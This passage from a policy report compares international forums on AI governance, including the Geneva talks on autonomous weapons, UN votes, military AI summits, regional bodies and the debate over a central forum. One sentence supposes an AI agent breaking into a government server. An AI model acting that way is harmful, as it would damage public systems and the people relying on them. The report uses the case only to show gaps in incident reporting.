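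A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it recognises meets this definition. A drone that a soldier steers into a tank does not, and neither does software that proposes targets to an officer who then orders the strike, even if the officer approves every suggestion within seconds.

States discuss autonomous weapons in three forums: meetings of an arms convention in Geneva, the UN General Assembly, and a series of summits on military AI. The Global Dialogue's mandate excludes these weapons. Because the three forums deal with nearly the same problem, differences in their results are easier to trace to the forums themselves.

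### The expert group in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Each of its five protocols covers a different kind of weapon. The 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, and it did so before any army had brought them into regular use, so the convention has dealt with a new weapon in time at least once. But blinding lasers mattered little to the big armies, which could keep their other lasers.

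Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. Most of the work takes place in a Group of Governmental Experts, which shares its name with the small cyber groups but is open to all 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Every decision needs consensus.

In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for their use because nobody can pass accountability to a machine. States must check whether a new weapon is legal and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire it. They should also avoid holding back peaceful technology. The principles do not specify how much control a human must keep, which was the main dispute.

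A new mandate in 2023 let the group work on that question without settling whether the answer would be law. The group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, wrote a draft called the "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. According to a United Nations transcript, the group spent 30 days on it in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. By comparison, the Global Dialogue has at most two days a year for all of civilian AI.

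The extra time allowed for precise work. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes technical debates over how to define autonomous weapons and over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", the draft's standard for using them lawfully. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and they repeated this at the convention's annual meeting that November. Reaching Critical Will noted that the meeting skipped its general debate and finished in 31 minutes. A year later, more than 70 states backed the draft.

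After more than twelve years, the group agreed on 5 September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's mandate was to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, according to Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Campaigners quoted in Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Even so, a definition that both Washington and Moscow have accepted is worth having, and neither of the other forums has produced one.

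### The Review Conference of November 2026

At their Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, the parties then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. During the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) also names Israel among the opponents.

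*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is second-hand.

| When | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
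| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to codify existing law, with new rules where appropriate |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres had asked the delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused those words, among others. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow that allowed any negotiations.

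The group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because the experts are to write an instrument rather than just its elements. But the experts need consensus on the text, and the parties will need consensus on its legal form.

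### Why consensus fails

The consensus rule is demanding, even when each party is very likely to agree. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Under a two-thirds rule, the same text would be almost certain to pass.

Real objections follow a pattern and depend on one another. Human Rights Watch (2024) blames a handful of military powers, "notably India, Israel, Russia, and the United States", for using the rule to hold up the talks. Other governments with doubts can stay quiet while one of these objects. A smaller forum would therefore not have solved the problem. A meeting of only the ten leading military powers would have included most of the same objectors and few of the governments that pressed them to accept limits.

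The narrow mandate therefore helped with definitions and technical wording, where more time and expertise could bring governments closer together. It didn't help with binding rules, because the objectors already understood the proposal and didn't want it.

It may even have made bargaining harder. In a broader negotiation, supporters of a treaty could offer something in return, such as access to technology. In Geneva they could only give up their own wording, and by Saturday morning they had given up most of it.

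### The General Assembly and its votes

Austria has led resolutions on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly since 2023. No single state can block a resolution there. A draft goes first to the First Committee, where all members discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Russia, India, Belarus, Mali; Niger in committee only |
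| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Included Russia and the United States |

In October 2026 the First Committee passed another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The resolutions have asked for fairly little, and none of them started negotiations on a treaty. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General on the views of governments and others. The second called informal consultations in New York, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The third urged the Geneva group to finish its draft with a view to future negotiations.

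The New York consultations, held over two days in May 2025, were the first talks on the subject to include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. About a third of UN members, many of them small or poor countries, do not belong to the Geneva convention. Delegates in New York could also raise matters that fit badly into a convention on the laws of war, such as police use of these weapons, human rights and the danger that armed groups will acquire them. But the meeting was informal and could not make decisions.

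A vote also puts each government's position on record. In Geneva, by contrast, a government that dislikes a proposal can often weaken it in a closed meeting and then join the consensus on what remains. China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye abstained in the 2023 vote, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Human Rights Watch lists all four, along with India, among the states investing heavily in autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025, after a change of president.

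Voting can also show which proposals have less support. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed both.

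A majority in the Assembly cannot bind the minority. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and a treaty that the Assembly adopted by vote would bind only the states that joined it. Consensus is supposed to overcome this by producing a text the military powers can accept. Weakening the text somewhat is worthwhile if those powers then accept it. In Geneva the majority made its concessions first, and neither Russia nor the United States promised to accept a binding protocol in return.

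### The missed deadline of 2026

In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president urged states to finish negotiating a binding instrument by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Geneva group's chair thought states would miss the deadline. In August the two leaders repeated their call and said the Review Conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

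States missed the target. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it less strictly, as a deadline for starting negotiations, but states missed that too.

The ICRC says autonomous weapons are already a reality. Activists cited by the Associated Press say drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale. Governments will find it harder to accept a limit once their armies depend on such drones.

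### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a third forum, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits bring together governments, companies and researchers, and cover all military uses of AI, including software that recommends targets, which the Geneva definition leaves out. The summits' texts are voluntary.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
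|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 states | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No |

At the Hague summit, both leading AI powers endorsed a single text on military AI within two days. In the Geneva talks, they had done so only through the forum's own consensus documents. The Hague text called for little more than responsible use and further discussion. The hosts had not invited Russia, which made agreement easier but the result less useful.

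China's refusal in Seoul is harder to explain by the blueprint's content alone. The blueprint included a passage on human control over nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi affirmed a narrower version of that idea with Biden in Lima. Beijing may have objected to other passages, or it may have preferred to make the commitment directly to Washington.

The A Coruña principles called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remain free. Later the same month the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt mainly with growth and access to AI. Evidently, even a voluntary text can be unacceptable to a military power if it concerns weapons.

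### What each forum had and lacked

| Question | Geneva convention | General Assembly | Military AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room? | 128 parties, including the main military powers | All 193 member states | States the host invites, companies and researchers |
| How candid can they be? | Public sessions; hard bargaining behind closed doors | Public votes and statements; informal consultations | Mostly public sessions |
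| What expertise do they have? | Lawyers, soldiers, technical specialists and the ICRC | Mainly diplomats; outside experts at the consultations | Defence officials, companies and researchers |
| What came out? | Eleven principles and an agreed definition | Yearly resolutions | Three voluntary texts |
| What followed? | Two more years of drafting | One round of consultations; no treaty talks | Fewer endorsements in 2026 |

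The forums depended on each other to some extent. The Assembly's votes put pressure on the Geneva group to finish, and the group produced wording that the Assembly had neither the time nor the specialists to write. But the objectors could cite the Geneva talks whenever somebody proposed moving the discussion to New York, and the mandate for 2027 and 2028 lets them keep doing so.

### The landmine treaty as a way out

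Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to look elsewhere. Their favourite precedent, the landmine ban, began with a similar failure. In 1996 the parties to the Geneva convention tightened its rules on landmines but could not agree to ban those that target people. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban.

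The willing states negotiated outside the UN, under rules that allowed them to decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, and more than 160 eventually joined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Members have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped.

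The landmine treaty worked without the great powers partly because a country that cleared its own fields became safer whatever Russia did. In Barrett's scheme, much of the benefit came from adding up separate efforts. A ban on autonomous weapons depends more on mutual restraint, since a state that gives them up may still have to face them in battle. Even the landmine treaty has come under strain where members feared a neighbour outside it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left.

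Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

A treaty among willing states could still do some good. It could stop members from selling autonomous weapons to governments fighting civil wars or using them in their own policing, and require members' armies to ask what an ally's drones do during joint operations. It would do little about an arms race between the United States, China and Russia.

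Another precedent gives the UN a larger role. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. If a few states block the Geneva text in 2028, its supporters could try the same route. In 2013, however, the United States voted for the treaty, and the states that blocked it were not among the largest arms producers.

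## Regional bodies in Europe, Asia and Africa

States belong to a regional body mainly because of geography and may agree on little, unlike the states behind the landmine ban, which came together because they wanted the same treaty. But regional bodies already hold regular meetings, and they usually have a secretariat and sometimes a court, so their members can discuss AI without first setting up a forum.

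### What neighbours can do better

Some regions have institutions that help enforce agreements between governments. The European Commission helps enforce the AI Act in all 27 EU states. The Council of Europe is a separate organisation with 46 member states. People in those states can take their government to the European Court of Human Rights, including over its use of AI, once their own courts have rejected their case.

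Neighbours also share languages and practical problems. Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages with little training data, and few delegates from other continents could help test a chatbot in Thai or Khmer. Xinhua's *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (2026) describes a chatbot on a learning platform run by the ASEAN Foundation in Jakarta, with support from Google's charitable arm. The chatbot uses SEA-LION, a family of open-source models for Southeast Asian languages.

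Regional meetings can also be easier to attend. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, African representatives complained that high visa refusal rates keep African experts out of global talks (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*). African experts would not need a European visa to attend a meeting in Addis Ababa, though many Africans also need visas for other African countries.

A region can take a common position to a larger forum. If one speaker represented all 54 African members of the UN, a round of five-minute speeches would be almost four and a half hours shorter. But a joint statement can hide disagreement, as the Group of 77's silence on human rights hid Uruguay's view.

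### What a region cannot control

Most regions have no company that builds frontier AI. Their governments can set conditions for selling a model in their territory, but they cannot decide whether a company in California or Beijing trains it or publishes its weights. The EU has more influence than other regions because few companies want to lose its market.

Regional rules can also differ. A company that sells software for screening job applicants faces legal duties in the EU but only voluntary advice from ASEAN. A single region's rules can change too. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, so any government that had planned to copy them must now wait to see how they work.

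### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. A committee drafted it over two years, and the Council adopted it in May 2024. The EU and 11 states from outside the Council took part in the drafting, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general, lists the 11 states as the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See.

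States that join must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. Among other things, they must:

- give people enough information to challenge AI-based decisions that significantly affect their rights
- tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine
- assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban
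- set up effective oversight of compliance
- report regularly to the other parties

The convention does not ban any specific use of AI and largely lets each state choose its own methods. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Much of the work of training a frontier model therefore falls outside the convention.

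### The concession on private companies

The negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover both companies and public authorities, while the United States wanted it to cover only public authorities, with the option of including companies.

Under the compromise, the obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

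By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed three declarations on how to treat companies under the convention. Norway and the EU chose to apply the convention's principles to companies, and the EU said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures.

The convention would have done little about the Medicare breach, even if it had been in force. Australia helped negotiate it but has not signed. The United States has signed, but ratifying would still have left it free to choose how to deal with OpenAI.

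Openness to outsiders had a second drawback. At the request of the United States, the committee moved the drafting into a group limited to states that might join. Campaigners, companies and academics could still contribute to the committee's wider work, but they could not attend the meetings where governments settled the wording.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. Fifteen are members of the organisation, five are countries from outside it (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the EU, which acts for its 27 members.

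States that sign the treaty are not bound by its obligations until they ratify it, and by 23 October 2026 only the EU had done so. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May.

The convention takes effect just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

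The Europeans accepted a weaker rule on companies partly to keep the United States involved, and have gained little from it so far. President Biden's administration signed the treaty, but its successor rejects global governance of AI and seems unlikely to ratify it. As in the talks on autonomous weapons, the side that wanted stricter rules conceded before the other side had committed.

The Americans are only partly to blame for the delay, because members of the Council of Europe could bring the convention into force without them, but none had ratified it by October. The concession may also have made it easier for Japan and Canada to sign.

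A treaty that starts slowly can still gain wide membership. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2001 and took almost three years to enter into force, but it now has more than 75 parties, including the United States and Japan.

### The ASEAN guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) chose to issue guidance on AI rather than binding rules. In February 2024 its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which is for organisations that design or use AI in the region. EU officials had lobbied Asian governments to adopt binding rules like the EU's, with little success.

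Singapore did much to shape the guide, which borrows heavily from the country's own framework for companies. ASEAN also sent a draft to technology firms including Meta, Google and IBM for comment. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and gives practical advice on applying them. For example, it recommends that companies decide how closely people should supervise a system, based on how likely and severe any harm would be. A medical diagnosis would probably need a human check, but a film recommendation might not.

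Members agreed quickly on a voluntary guide, which suits a region that ranges from Singapore, with its large technology sector, to much poorer countries such as Laos. But companies do not have to report whether they follow the guide, so nobody can say how much effect it has had.

In 2025, ASEAN published a supplement to the guide covering generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, and that October its leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. Viet Nam went further and passed a binding AI law in December 2025. The guide allowed this, but companies in the region now face different rules in different countries.

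### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, focuses on development. The African Union Commission prepared it with African experts and consulted member states. It covers the risks of AI, but puts more emphasis on what African countries lack, such as computing power, data, skills and investment, and on uses of AI in farming, health and education. The plan runs from 2025 to 2030 and begins with national strategies, institutions and fundraising.

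In April 2025, 49 African countries backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. Raising the money will be much harder. Richardson reports a complaint at the Global Dialogue that many African states sign treaties but don't implement them at home. The African Union adopted its convention on cyber security and data protection in 2014, but the convention took nine years to enter into force.

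The strategy is not binding. *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), by the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, warns that without a binding common framework based on the strategy, African states will keep negotiating one by one with larger blocs. It also raises the concern that outside powers will use selective incentives to split the continent. Some states had already joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization individually.

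### APEC, with both AI powers at the table

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a regional forum with an unusually useful membership, which includes the United States, China and Taiwan. Taiwan can take part, under the name "Chinese Taipei", because APEC's members call themselves economies rather than states.

APEC's leaders adopted an AI plan for 2026 to 2030 at their 2025 summit in South Korea. President Trump skipped the leaders' session, while President Xi used the summit to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization. China chaired APEC in 2026 and put AI on the agenda at meetings from ministers' talks to the leaders' summit.

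APEC ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July and issued the Chengdu Statement (APEC, 2026), which encouraged members to spread AI to small businesses, teach people to use it and share technology voluntarily "on mutually acceptable terms". The ministers also supported open-source models with strong security, in the same month that China and the United States were both considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. They named data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse as risks, but did not mention a loss of human control.

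A forum on AI the next day set a similar agenda and promised further policy discussions. Its participants thought the challenge was now putting AI to use rather than building more powerful models, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026).

Before APEC leaders met in Shenzhen in November, the Chinese chair of the officials' talks said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). He spoke a day after Washington announced new chip restrictions aimed at Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres.

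Singh (2026) notes in *Shenzhen APEC* that all 21 APEC members adopted the leaders' text. In the section on innovation, the leaders named AI only when they mentioned the 2025 plan. The ministers had warned of the misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies", but the leaders wrote of "digital and emerging technologies", possibly because Washington now prefers the name "super intelligence". A separate statement on jobs promised training and worker protection. It also assigned a working group to carry this out, with progress reports in APEC officials' annual review, which is more follow-up than most AI summits have had.

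Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, saw "more pomp and circumstance than substance". That is fair on AI, if a little harsh on the training plans. APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so it was never likely to limit frontier AI. But the summit brought Trump and Xi to the same city, where they held the separate talks that produced the pledge on military AI.

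| Question | Council of Europe | ASEAN | African Union | APEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in the room? | 46 members; for the AI treaty, also the EU and 11 other states | 11 members | 55 members | 21 economies, including the United States, China and Taiwan |
| How candid can they be? | Closed drafting group for the treaty | Officials can talk in private | Officials can talk in private | Private talks, then a text everyone accepts |
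| What expertise do they have? | Human rights lawyers; advice from companies and academics | Officials; comments from technology firms | African experts; few frontier developers | Digital ministries and business advisers |
| What came out? | A binding treaty | A voluntary guide | A development strategy | Voluntary plans and statements |
| What followed? | 21 signatures; one ratification by October 2026 | A supplement and plans for a safety network | A proposed $60 billion fund | Yearly reports on the jobs statement |

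### Whether regional positions changed a global text

The 2026 Global Dialogue may show regional influence. IT-Online (2026) reports that the consultations before it included regional ones, and most of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa. The co-chairs' summary then prominently featured the AI divide.

But the General Assembly had put that subject on the agenda before the consultations began, so its presence in the summary is weak evidence of regional influence. The summary's point that countries need "capacity, not access alone", as UN Innovation Network records it, is a more likely sign of such influence. Richardson heard delegates say much the same in Geneva. But the idea was common among developing countries, and nobody can trace it to one region.

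It is also unclear whether the regions had firm positions to bring. Four days before the Dialogue opened, Research ICT Africa was still urging African delegations to arrive with a coordinated position based on the continental strategy. Civil society groups and universities from Latin America and the Caribbean prepared a joint paper, *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), but they did not speak for their governments. At a side event in Geneva, speakers from the region were still calling for a collective voice.

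Regional talks had a clearer effect on the debate over autonomous weapons. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty, and Caribbean states made a similar call that September in Trinidad and Tobago. The General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons, later that year, acknowledged both conferences but did not open negotiations on a treaty.

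## One central forum or several that share the work

Latin American and Caribbean governments took their call for a treaty on autonomous weapons from two regional conferences to the General Assembly, although an expert group in Geneva was already discussing the same weapons. These forums form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject, with none above the others. Civilian AI also has a regime complex, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many people had come to expect overlapping institutions for particular uses of AI.

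Work on AI incident reporting is spread across several forums. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents when they met at Évian in 2026. The OECD already had a definition of an incident, and Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common way to report one. Costa Rica made a similar proposal at the UN's Global Dialogue, and the United States and China planned their own channel. Yet if an AI agent broke into a government server tomorrow, none of these forums would be responsible for warning every other country that runs the same software.

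Overlap also allows forum shopping, taking an issue to the forum most likely to give the result one wants. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) lists four ways to do it: move to another forum, leave one, create a new one, or work in several at once and make them compete. On autonomous weapons, supporters of a treaty turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Opponents could point to the talks in Geneva, where they can each veto a decision.

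Powerful states are usually better at moving a subject to the forum they prefer. When developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body, richer countries pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the developing countries' protests.

### The case for and against a central body

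Cihon and colleagues use "centralisation" to mean putting an issue under the authority of a single umbrella body. They treat it as a matter of degree and draw their evidence mainly from trade, the environment and labour.

One argument for a central forum is that it can hold more political power. The WTO has so much power that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The UN Environment Programme has no such authority over the many environmental treaties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree to correct this.

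A central body can also be cheaper. It needs one secretariat and one team of AI specialists, who are scarce and expensive. Poorer states and campaign groups have fewer meetings to attend.

The first argument against centralisation is that large institutions are slow to build and hard to change. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. This comparison exaggerates the effect of size, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. But Cihon and colleagues add that talks on new technologies tend to drag when a few states have far more at stake than the rest or when companies know more than governments, both of which are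 true of AI.

A central body can be hard to reform once it exists. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to change how it made rules. A single body also lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts, although splitting the work among ten forums could still favor a large company that can afford to lobby in all of them over a small country that can't defend its interests in each. And if a prominent AI institution failed publicly, governments might lose interest in better plans.

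The second argument is that stricter rules tend to reduce participation. Negotiators made most of the 2015 Paris climate agreement legally non-binding so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. This left every other party with a weaker agreement, and the United States left anyway. A central body for AI would probably have to either limit its membership or loosen its rules.

Forum shopping and coordination could each support the case for one central forum or for several. A central body makes it harder for states to escape an unwelcome rule by going elsewhere, but also harder to get around a deadlock. It can prevent contradictions between rules, but separate bodies sometimes manage this too. Many trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, though it took decades.

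Cihon and colleagues therefore leave the choice open. They think the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists, and that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps.

### How the predictions have held up

Their safest prediction, that fragmentation would persist, has come true. The trade-off between strictness and participation has also turned out much as they described. The New Delhi Declaration, whose principles are voluntary, won the support of 89 countries and the EU. The Council of Europe's negotiators repeated the Paris bargain when they loosened their treaty's rule on companies, partly to accommodate the United States, which has not ratified the treaty.

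The evidence on speed is weaker. The G7 published its code of conduct a little over five months after starting work on it, while the UN took 22 months to get from a proposal to a two-day discussion. But nobody has tried to build a central regulator for AI, and the Global Partnership on AI, with at most 29 members, spent years achieving little.

Two expectations have fared worse. Cihon and colleagues hoped that splitting military AI into narrow treaties might let the great powers accept some of them. But Russia and the United States resisted a binding protocol even on the narrow subject of autonomous weapons. They also suggested that leading companies gave the OECD priority over the UN. But in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the Security Council, while Meta had never filed a report under the OECD's scheme.

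In 2020 it was unclear whether the forums would coordinate or conflict, and since then they have done both. The OECD absorbed the Global Partnership on AI and runs the G7's questionnaire, while the United States and China have each started an organisation that the other has not joined.

### Strengthening what exists

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, call this set of institutions a weak regime complex, because some bodies use each other's work but most operate separately. The separation often does no harm, since diplomats discussing weapons have little to learn from engineers who write risk standards for businesses. It matters more when governments adopt the same principle and apply it in opposite ways. All G20 members support fairness in AI, but the EU restricts facial recognition on fairness grounds, while China permits technology that identifies people's ethnicity.

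Roberts and colleagues identify two obstacles to a new central agency. States see AI as a way to gain an advantage over rivals, and international institutions already suffer from old procedures and overlapping mandates. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would also need access to private companies' work across many sectors, which would require powers that no international body has had. They add that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials. This is true of copying a finished model, but less so of training a frontier model, which depends on chips that very few companies can make.

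They would rather connect the existing bodies through common targets, shared information, partnerships and a procedure for settling conflicts. One expert organisation would supply the evidence. In 2024 they doubted that the UN could create such an organisation and proposed the OECD as a stopgap. The G20 could make up for the OECD's narrow membership by assigning it projects, as it had done with international tax. The UN has since set up its Scientific Panel, so the stopgap is less necessary. Tax was also an awkward precedent, because poorer countries have pushed for a UN tax convention.

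Roberts and colleagues admit that governments and companies in a regime complex can shirk or break their promises. They take encouragement from climate policy, where the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit led governments to rely less on a single global agreement and more on separate action by states, cities and companies. That approach suits emissions better than open-weight models, because a single release can undo everyone else's restraint.

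### The Brookings network and the UN roadmap

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, a group of researchers from Washington and Brussels, have made the most enthusiastic case for many forums. In *Should the UN govern global AI?* (2024), they argued that the UN has an essential role in bringing countries together and widening access to AI, but should not displace other efforts. In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), they compared AI governance to the internet, which has no central government and can reroute traffic when a connection fails. Similarly, governments that get stuck in one forum can continue in another. Some duplication is even useful, because several attempts at the same problem amount to an experiment.

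The comparison with the internet has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. AI raises far more political questions than routing data does, and engineers had to add security to the internet after it was built. Computers on the internet follow shared protocols, which governments do not. States can take a proposal that fails in Geneva to New York, but they would still lack Russia's consent. Brookings receives donations from Meta and Microsoft, which any rules would affect, though it says donors do not influence its findings.

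Camelli and de Mooij (2026) take the opposing view that the UN must lead. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, they argue that rules left to clubs and markets will reflect the interests of the few who control the technology. They cite UN figures showing that American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres other organisations use for AI work.

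Their plan is a single Global AI Governance Roadmap with six annexes:

- a common framework for testing frontier models
- a declaration on trustworthy information, including during elections
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a way to make different countries' rules work together
- a paper on how to divide the work among institutions

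Governments would agree on the outline at the first Dialogue, draft the annexes afterwards and send the result to the General Assembly. The process would take about two years. The Roadmap would not replace bodies such as UNESCO or the organisations that write technical standards. Brookings would also keep the other forums, but the two differ on whether governments should also negotiate one common text at the UN.

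Both sides of the wider debate cite climate policy. Camelli and de Mooij say it advanced only when governments gathered scattered efforts into a single framework, while Roberts and colleagues blame central bargaining for decades of failure. The Paris Agreement partly fits both accounts, because it is a universal text under which each country writes its own pledge. A roadmap on that model could record and compare what countries and forums do without having to assign them duties.

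The first Dialogue departed from the plan, ending with the co-chairs' own summary and no agreed outline. The UN has also given the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. With a single document, a quarrel over elections could also hold up the annex on testing frontier models. Governments could avoid this by adopting each annex separately.

### Who decides where an issue goes

Any plan for sharing the work has to settle who picks the forum for each issue. The table compares four plans. They mostly don't specify how to handle disputes and gaps, so the last two columns give the likely result.

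| Plan | Who picks the forum | If two forums claim an issue | If none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by severity | Experts classify the risk; nobody has clear power to move it up | The dispute becomes one about how severe the risk is | It stays with technical experts |
| Division by subject | UN leaders and agencies, with advice from working groups | Agencies negotiate or duplicate each other's work | The UN can assign it or create a body |
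| The UN as conductor | Each forum decides for itself; the UN suggests | The UN can bring them together but not overrule them | The UN can raise it at the Dialogue |
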